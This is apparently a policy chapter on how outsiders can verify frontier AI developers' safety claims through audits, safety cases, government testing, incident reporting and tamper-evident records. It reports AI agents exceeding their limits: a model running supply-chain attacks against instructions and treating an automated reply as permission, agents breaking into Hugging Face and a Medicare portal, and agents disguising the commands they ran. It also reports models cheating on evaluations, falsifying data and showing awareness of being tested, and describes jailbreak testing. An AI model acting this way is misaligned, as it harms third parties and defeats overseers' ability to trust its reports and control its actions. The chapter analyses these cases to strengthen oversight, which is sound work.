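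A system card reports what the developer found when it tested a particular model, and it can contain much evidence that is unflattering to the company. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats its new coding model as High in cybersecurity because the model passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations. OpenAI discloses that technical problems limited it to 34 of the 40 challenges in one public benchmark, and that the simulated networks in its own test had no defenders. An outsider can repeat the public benchmark and catch a false score, but mostly has to trust OpenAI's result on the simulated networks because that test is the company's own.

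A risk report covers the company's overall situation, including models it uses only internally. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic publishes its reports every three to six months, and they contain threat models, evidence, mitigations and reviews of past decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a serious gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend), although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

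A developer's own rating of catastrophic risk is hard to prove wrong. A year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk for that year was 1% or 10%. Critics can more easily challenge the facts and reasoning behind the rating, if the developer has published them. A safety case sets these out as an explicit argument, so readers can see which facts the conclusion depends on.

Certification of a management system requires an outside body to examine the company. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certified company must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

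This makes the certificate the most independently checked of the six forms, and the examination behind it is a narrow audit in the sense used here. But the certificate may be the least informative about any particular model. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can exclude controls it considers irrelevant if it justifies doing so. Large could hold a valid certificate while releasing a dangerous model, as long as it followed a documented process for accepting the risk.

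| Form | What the developer commits itself to | What would show the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Bare self-declaration | A general statement that it complies | Often nothing specific, unless the law defines the duty |
| Safety framework | Tests, thresholds and responses for future models | A release without a promised test or safeguard |
| System card | Results for one model | A failed attempt to repeat the tests, or internal records with different results |
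| Risk report | A judgement of the overall risk, with reasons | Omitted incidents, wrong facts or reasons that do not support the judgement |
| Safety case | An explicit argument, with assumptions and conditions | A false assumption, a broken condition or a gap in the argument |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A working system for managing AI | Required procedures that staff do not follow |

### A safety case, step by step

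Safety cases come from industries where accidents are rare but very harmful. British offshore oil operators have had to submit them to a regulator since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) provides a template for AI. In its example, a developer pays testers to break its safeguards, uses the effort they needed to estimate how many real attackers would succeed, and keeps updating the estimate after release.

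Suppose Large uses a simplified version for a model that is good at hacking:

- **Top claim:** releasing the model adds very little to the risk of serious cyberattacks.
- **First argument:** getting past the safeguards takes more effort than most attackers will spend. As evidence, Large reports that its testers needed 200 hours on average to find a method that worked.
- **Second argument:** Large will discover and block any working method before many people use it. As evidence, it reports that in practice drills its staff noticed new methods within a day and blocked them within three.

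A critic would probably question the 200-hour figure first. If an attacker spends 40 hours and has the same chance of success in each hour, an average of 200 hours means the attacker has about an 18% chance of getting through. But if skilled attackers need only 10 hours on average, the chance rises to 98%. The first argument therefore depends on Large's unstated assumption that its testers are about as skilled as the attackers who matter.

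The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows that this objection is realistic. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", which get a model to produce forbidden material across many different requests. They found six that worked completely, or one every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours. With up to 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the requests in a set OpenAI provided.

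The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The testers worked with earlier models, and the institute had practised on OpenAI's previous systems and did not have to meet the same definition of success. OpenAI noted that more skilled groups found jailbreaks faster and that the filter was only one of several safeguards. But it also concluded from its testers' results that getting past the filter required a high level of effort. In a safety case, OpenAI would have had to say for which attackers this was true.

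The critic could then question whether the two arguments are independent. An attacker skilled enough to break the safeguards in 10 hours may also know how to avoid notice, so the drills may be weak evidence about the most dangerous users. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends this kind of scrutiny, in which a reviewer follows the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion and looks for weak inferences, unstated assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds. Stated conditions are especially useful to an assessor. If Large's case depends on its monitoring system and the system fails for a week, the case does not hold for that week, even if nobody is harmed.

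A safety case covers only the dangers its author chose to include. Large's argument about criminals who misuse a released model could be sound and still not apply to an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where agents attacked another company during testing.

### What gives a company's word some weight

Liability for false statements gives a developer a reason to be accurate. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance and sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

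Whether a penalty of this size deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking a commitment. Suppose Large could launch a model a week earlier by skipping a promised test, and so gain $5 million in sales, about 5% of its normal weekly revenue. A $1 million penalty alone would not make running the test worthwhile, even if the state were certain to find out. If inspectors examined a random quarter of all releases and always noticed a skipped test, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh that gain. Large would also risk embarrassment, lost customers and private lawsuits, which may matter more than the fine to a company that sells to banks and governments.

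Liability can also make self-reporting less informative. A company that risks a penalty for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make a vague one. "We will run these four tests before every release" is easier to enforce than "we will evaluate our models appropriately", so a cautious lawyer would prefer the second. The law can limit this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

Random inspections would raise the chance of detection, but SB 53 doesn't provide for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The organisation campaigns for stricter AI rules, but its description fits the text of the law.

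Inspectors and courts also need records made at the time. If Large keeps the original test logs along with the system card, an investigator can compare them years later instead of relying on what employees remember. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years. But a duty to keep records is of limited use if the company can delay handing them over.

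Employees often know that a developer's statement is false long before an outsider could. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom, recommended protecting whistleblowers as one of the main ways to make the industry more transparent, alongside third-party evaluation. SB 53 followed this advice. It protects employees who report certain catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and exempts their reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest.

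The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who saw falsified results might not be covered. It applies to reports made to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but not to conversations with journalists or outside evaluators. The OpenAI employees who believed they had lost their jobs over their contact with evaluators were in this less protected position.

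### How self-reporting has performed

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on testing by outsiders and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public behaviour matched these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

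These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security could score zero because it told the public nothing about it, possibly for good reason, since a detailed description of its defences would help thieves. The study therefore shows that readers of 11 companies' public statements had no basis for believing the companies had kept the promise, but it doesn't show that the companies left their weights unprotected.

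A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex tested a more precise, legally binding commitment. OpenAI released the model in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to follow its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The allegation concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging the developer's research. The Midas Project argued that the framework required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently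 for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

OpenAI came close to conceding the rest of the argument when it acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of models used internally would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report. Under OpenAI's framework, this internal document contains the evidence that safeguards work, and a group of senior staff reviews it before advising the company's leaders on deployment, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI therefore probably broke its commitment if the framework required the safeguards; otherwise, the inadequate monitoring was no breach.

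OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that the safeguards were necessary whatever the model's autonomy. At least one outside reader had understood it that way long before the dispute. In April 2025, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating for large-scale internal use, but qualified this with "probably". The post supports both the Midas Project's claim that its reading is the natural one and OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear.

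Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the evidence was weak. The company said it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had relied on its own experts' judgement and on substitutes such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work. OpenAI may still have been right about the model, but under its interpretation the company would have avoided a safety duty based on its own judgement of an ability it could not measure well.

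The public evidence counts somewhat against OpenAI but doesn't settle the matter. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. An auditor with internal access could have looked for evidence unavailable to outsiders, such as emails or drafts showing how staff understood the rule before the model existed. If staff had always applied the rule only to highly autonomous models, the company's explanation would be much more convincing.

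The dispute also shows the value of publishing specific commitments. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published the framework and the weaknesses of its monitoring. Nolan quotes Johnston calling the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more than that companies adopt a plan of their choice, describe it honestly and follow it until they change it.

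In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but was not following its own policies. The state says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state sued under laws against unfair or fraudulent business practices and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement.

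The court has not ruled on any of this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. That could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty, so general business law may be a stronger check on developers' statements than the law written to regulate them.

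The case also shows how hard it is to get records. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The state can issue subpoenas and has still spent two months arguing over basic information, so a journalist or a customer has little hope of checking a system card.

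### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has relied on companies' own staff for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them. Under this arrangement, Boeing's staff did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017.

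The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push its nose down. The original design let MCAS move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees each time it activated. Boeing later raised this limit to about 2.5 degrees and let the system operate at low speeds. MCAS could activate on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings caused it to push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people.

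A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reviewed the certification in 2019 and concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess whether Boeing's work on the system was adequate. Different parts of the agency had received fragments of information about the changes, and nobody had put them together. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

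In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, and admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. By then, Congress had given the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and restricted what it could delegate.

Delegation did not always fail like this. Manufacturers' employees had done certification work for decades while air travel became extremely safe, and the FAA could hardly have certified aircraft without their expertise. But they worked within detailed public standards, and the FAA could take back any task it had delegated. A frontier developer writes most of its own standards, and in California no official has to approve its findings before a release.

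MCAS also became more dangerous after the early assessments, as an AI model can after its developer writes a risk report. Large might report that its agents can't reach the internet, then connect them a month later for a customer. If the employee who makes the change doesn't tell the employee who wrote the report, the company's statement will be false even though neither of them lied.

### Having an outsider review the developer's report

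In a mixed approach, the developer produces the evidence and an outsider publishes a critique of it. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. For the first review, a pilot in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) asked follow-up questions and obtained further non-public evidence, and both organisations revised their documents several times as a result. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and found the redactions justified on balance.

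Later reviews were more critical. In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that the reasoning was weak in several places. METR's main disagreement was about whether Anthropic's alignment tests would have detected a problem if there had been one. This resembles the critic's question about the 200 hours. In its review two months later, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

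Reviewers seem to benefit from having reviewed the same company before. For the May review, METR could draw on non-public information it had received for an earlier one. A reviewer that sees several reports from the same company can also notice when an argument changes or a troublesome statistic disappears.

The approach saves scarce experts time because the developer does the slow work of collecting evidence and writing the argument. It also limits what the experts can find. METR has pointed out that reviewing a developer's argument differs from building an independent case for or against a model's safety. The Frontier Model Forum similarly separates assessments that check the developer's work from those in which outsiders apply their own methods. A reviewer can notice that Large's safety case ignores skilled attackers, but is much less likely to notice a model that Large never disclosed.

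These reviews remain largely voluntary. Anthropic's policy commits it only to working towards a practice of comprehensive, public outside review. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when that report appeared. Anthropic did have its own model Mythos 5 review the report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. This may be an easy way to catch factual errors, but a review by the developer's own model is not independent, least of all on whether the developer's models can be trusted.

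In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory outside review for developers of advanced models (Anthropic, 2026). Each developer would have to publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a system card whenever it released a covered model or added a major new capability. The evaluator who reviewed the risk report would have to protect secrets such as a model's architecture and size, but could otherwise publish freely, including about how the developer behaved during the review. This might discourage developers from withholding documents or pressing for gentler wording.

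Anthropic has a commercial interest in this proposal, since it already pays for much of the work and the law would impose similar costs on its competitors. The proposal also has developers hire their own evaluators, which raises problems of selection and payment. But Anthropic proposed that complying with the federal rules should give a developer no immunity and no presumption against liability under state law, so a company with a favourable review could still be sued for what its model did.

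## Evidence from government tests, outside researchers, incidents and technical checks

Besides audits and the developer's own safety documents, evidence can come from government laboratories that test models, independent researchers who look for flaws, and incident reports from victims, developers and their employees. Specialised hardware can also produce records that are very hard to fake. These sources can expose false claims, but they mostly cover what a model did on particular occasions, so they rarely show whether the developer met its duties. Most of them also depend on the developer to grant access, notice a problem or report it.

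| Evidence | Who produces it | Access needed | What it can show | Where it is blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests | Public institutes | The model, often before release and without some safeguards | Dangerous abilities and behaviour under test conditions | The developer's conduct, and models it does not submit |
| Outside research | Academics, security specialists, journalists | The public product or published weights | That a flaw exists or a public claim is false | Internal models, test logs and release decisions |
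| Incident records | Developers, victims, employees | Logs, or a person who saw what happened | That a safeguard failed in practice | Events that nobody noticed or reported |
| Technical checks | Hardware and software that sign records | The developer's computers | That a given model got a given score, or that a record is unaltered | Whether the test was any good, and anything outside the system |

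### Government testing

The leading government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers give them early access to models under voluntary agreements, such as those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If a model's weights are public, AISI and CAISI can test it without the developer's permission. AISI reports that in 2026 the two jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. If Small had built its product on Kimi K3, it could cite that result for free, though the result would not cover the effects of Small's further training.

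Government testers can find problems that the developer missed. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites for its user, and found two new security flaws. CAISI's experts at first thought attackers could not exploit them. According to OpenAI, the experts later combined the flaws with another technique and could take over the agent's session in about half of their attempts. If they had stopped earlier, their findings would have been much more reassuring. A test that finds nothing therefore deserves limited weight unless readers know how hard the testers tried.

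In September 2026 AISI reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model. In several earlier incidents, models working on hacking exercises had attacked real software projects outside the exercise, and AISI tested whether Astra would do the same. It gave the model difficult simulated exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool and website, so no real system was at risk. The filters that normally block hacking were off.

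Astra completed a software supply chain attack (slipping harmful code into programs that other people use) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

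The rate depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes a summary of AISI's findings, reports that the model attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, although both figures appear to come from the same evaluation. The two accounts may count different runs or different acts, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

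Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test is much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its targets are fake offers little protection.

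AISI's result contrasts with one of OpenAI's own. When OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in simulation, its automated monitor raised 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be right, because a model could behave better in everyday coding and worse when it is stuck on a hard hacking exercise. A regulator who had only OpenAI's comparison would not have known how Astra behaved in the hacking exercise.

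### From a test result to a legal finding

None of this shows whether OpenAI complied with the law. The frontier laws in California and Illinois set no maximum rate of bad behaviour, so a rate of 29.2% does not break them. A rate of zero would not show that a developer had published its framework or kept the promises in it. AISI also tested the model without filters that customers' requests pass through, so OpenAI might have met a duty to release a safe product even though the model behind the filters was unsafe.

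Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable before a test result can become a finding on compliance, and government testers generally leave that decision to others. AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI made no policy recommendations, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes. AISI's testers had found some way around the safeguards of every system they tried. If the law had treated any successful bypass as a violation, all of those systems would have been illegal. A law that allowed some bypasses would need to specify how many, and by whom.

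Government tests are more useful for checking how a developer has classified its own model, because many promises in safety frameworks apply only above a certain level of ability. OpenAI's framework classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In December 2026 AISI published a test that comes close to this definition, in which models received an objective but no advice on how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra each took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

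OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, and the test result supports that rating. If OpenAI had chosen a lower rating, a regulator would have had good reason to ask whether the company was avoiding safeguards that its framework required. The test would still not have been conclusive, because the network had no human defenders, some of its Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended.

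Scores also depend on how testers run the evaluations. AISI has found that raising the limit on a model's computing power changes its measured ability, so a low score may reflect a low limit. It also found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which may explain some high scores.

### Outside researchers

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and anyone with a suitable computer can test an open-weight one. Like auditors with black-box access, outside researchers can prove that a flaw exists much more easily than they can rule one out. They also can't see a developer's internal models or release decisions.

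Researchers who do this work take some legal risk. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a company can close the account of someone who tests those safeguards. Researchers may also fear prosecution. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy does not stop companies from suing. Because it concerns security flaws, it may not help someone who tests whether a model treats people unfairly or gives advice on weapons.

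The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended a safe harbour for outside researchers, similar to the protection many companies offer to people who look for flaws in ordinary software. A legal safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one protects them from losing their accounts. SB 53 followed the report's advice on whistleblowers and incident reporting but gave outside researchers no safe harbour.

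Criminals could claim to be researchers to get legal protection. To reduce this danger, the law could, for example, protect only people who stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, avoid other users' data and tell the developer before anyone else.

Telling the developer first also creates evidence about its conduct. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing it. The report establishes when the company learned of the problem. Suppose Large promises in its framework to repair serious flaws promptly. If a researcher can show that Large left one in place for six months after receiving her email, she has evidence that it broke its promise, even without access to the company's records.

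Paying bounties for reported flaws attracts more people to test safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a filter against questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, four passed all eight levels and one found a universal jailbreak. If a company says only that nobody has claimed its bounty, without reporting how much effort people made, readers can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or few skilled people tried. The company also decides which flaws qualify, and it may require participants to keep their findings secret.

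Developers give invited researchers better access, but often very little time. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples at its two highest settings. According to OpenAI, Apollo does not consider the low rates substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

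### What incident reporting captures

An incident shows how safeguards performed outside a planned test. If Large's model breaks into another company's systems, at least one of Large's controls has probably failed. But Large may not have broken the law, because a company can follow every procedure it promised and still have an accident.

Reporting laws cover only some incidents. Illinois and California concentrate on deaths, injuries and risks on a catastrophic scale. The EU's code of practice is broader and sets deadlines according to the type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe that it happened, so they may never start for a company that doesn't look for incidents.

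In June 2026, for example, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending during an evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

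Government emails released in November show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives these dates, in Australian time:

- **June 19:** The agent breaks into the portal.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach internally after reviewing old test and training runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public.
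- **September 11:** Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline.
- **September 19:** The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It began the review only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Australia's systems had not detected the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over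 rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and accepted that it should have told the agency much sooner. A strict deadline would have shortened this part of the delay. If a 72-hour rule like the one in Illinois had covered the breach, OpenAI's report would have been due by about August 15. But the rule would not have shortened the first 54 days. The Illinois law would probably not have covered the breach anyway, because nobody was hurt. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

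Better monitoring can help developers detect incidents sooner. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in training in real time and had warned the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. AISI had a similar accident during one of its own tests in July, when agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Victims sometimes notice attacks too. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to Help Net Security.

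According to Information Age, OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents of this kind, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. That statement is better evidence than no statement, but outsiders cannot easily check how thorough the review was.

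A count of reported incidents is therefore a poor measure of safety. Suppose Large and a rival each have 20 incidents in a year. Large monitors its agents closely and reports the ten it notices, while the rival notices and reports only one. Judged by the reports alone, Large looks ten times as dangerous. A regulator who punished Large for reporting more incidents would give every developer a reason to look for them less carefully. The regulator needs to know how each company searches for incidents before comparing their reports, and an auditor could find that out.

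### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal an incident that their company has noticed but not reported. In the Medicare case, an OpenAI employee could have warned Australia in August, but probably not in June or July, because apparently nobody at the company had noticed the breach yet. Employees can also provide evidence that tests and incident reports leave out, such as whether managers ignored a warning or who decided to delay an announcement. This evidence can show that an apparent accident was misconduct.

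One employee may have seen only part of what happened, or may hold a grudge, so a regulator can use the employee's account to decide which emails and logs to demand, then rely mainly on those records. The law also has to protect the employee. SB 53 protects reports about catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 itself. The Medicare breach was probably neither, so someone who reported it might have had to rely on general employment law.

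### Technical checks

Logs and emails are useful evidence only if nobody has altered them. A tamper-evident log makes secret changes much harder by using hashes, short fingerprints computed from each entry's contents. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone at Large edits a test result from March, the hash of the edited entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Large could recalculate all the later entries, but an outsider could still detect the change if Large had been sending them the latest hash every day.

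Tamper-evident logging is well established, and web browsers rely on similar public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. But a tamper-evident log can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the company logged everything. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran one command while making it appear that they had run another, and even a perfect log would have preserved the false version.

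Specialised hardware can go further by showing that a particular model received a particular score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype in which the auditor never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the test questions. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. If Large and an auditor used this system, it would work as follows:

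1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up. Its chip records which software has loaded and signs that record with a secret key that nobody can extract. Large and the auditor check the signature and confirm that the software is the published version.
3. Large sends its model and the auditor sends the test, each encrypted so that only the sealed environment can read it.
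4. The environment runs the test and computes hashes of the model and the test.
5. It signs a statement linking those hashes to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, a sealed environment checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, and stops if it doesn't. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

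This would prevent Large from training its model on the secret test questions, or from submitting one model for testing and selling another. If Large changed the weights, the hash would change too, so the old score would no longer apply. However, the check would not cover filters and tools that ran outside the sealed environment, and a signed score on a poor test would still be weak evidence of safety. Everyone would also have to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack such systems.

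The prototype is far from ready for frontier models. Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's summary gives a multiple of 21.7, which matches the cost of an ordinary central processor without the sealed environment.)

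At that speed, the prototype could handle a short set of questions but not a long test of an agent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's December test used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. Even if the model wrote only a tenth of them and read the rest, the prototype would need about 46 days to generate that text.

Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in sealed environments could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. Frontier models need many such processors. These were already on sale when the paper was written, but could not yet be combined into one sealed environment.

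Cryptographers are working on an alternative that does not require trusting a hardware maker. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. Schnabl and colleagues say such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than their own method, so for large models they are still at the research stage.

Proving that a developer has no other models is harder still. A signed statement could show that Large tested the model it sells, even if Large also ran a more capable, untested model on computers that the system did not cover. To rule that out, inspectors would need a reliable account of all of Large's computing hardware and how it was being used. Brundage and colleagues reserve this kind of check for their highest level of assurance.

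## Whether an audit should be the only accepted proof

The case for accepting only audits is strong when the alternative is a developer's own word, but much weaker when the alternative combines several kinds of evidence that fail in different ways. It also depends on the requirement, since a government test can show a lot about whether a model is dangerous but very little about whether its developer kept its promises. Even a convincing case for compulsory audits would not show that a favourable audit should be accepted as sufficient proof.

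### The argument in five premises

A supporter of an audit-only rule could argue as follows:

1. Developers gain by overstating how well they comply.
2. Only an outsider with access to non-public information can correct for this.
3. No other evidence route, alone or in combination, gives comparable confidence.
4. If the law accepts several routes, the least compliant developers will take the easiest one.
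5. Enough able auditors exist, at a price that developers can bear.

Therefore the law should accept an independent audit as proof of compliance, and nothing else.

If developers had no reason to exaggerate, a signed declaration would be enough. If another way of showing compliance were as reliable as an audit, lawmakers would have little reason to forbid it. And if only audits were accepted and there were too few auditors, some honest developers could not prove that they were honest.

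Even if all five premises are true, they show only that every developer should need an audit. An audit-plus rule also requires an audit, so the argument supports that rule just as well. A supporter of an audit-only rule also has to show that further evidence isn't worth having once a regulator has a favourable audit.

### The incentive to overstate compliance

A developer that claims to meet a requirement can release its model sooner and avoid a penalty, whether or not the claim is true. The claim can be false without anyone lying, because staff who have spent months on a model may sincerely read an ambiguous test result in its favour.

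One objection is that the threat of lawsuits already deters developers from misrepresenting their safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. If Large had to pay for all the harm its models caused, it would lose money in the long run by overstating their safety.

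However, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, for an expected damage of $100 million. If Large would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its expected liability is only $20 million, and it would profit from any release worth more than that. Victims also have to prove what caused the harm, and the company often holds the records they need. Bessent was arguing against liability exemptions for AI companies, not against audits, and lawmakers can impose both liability and audits.

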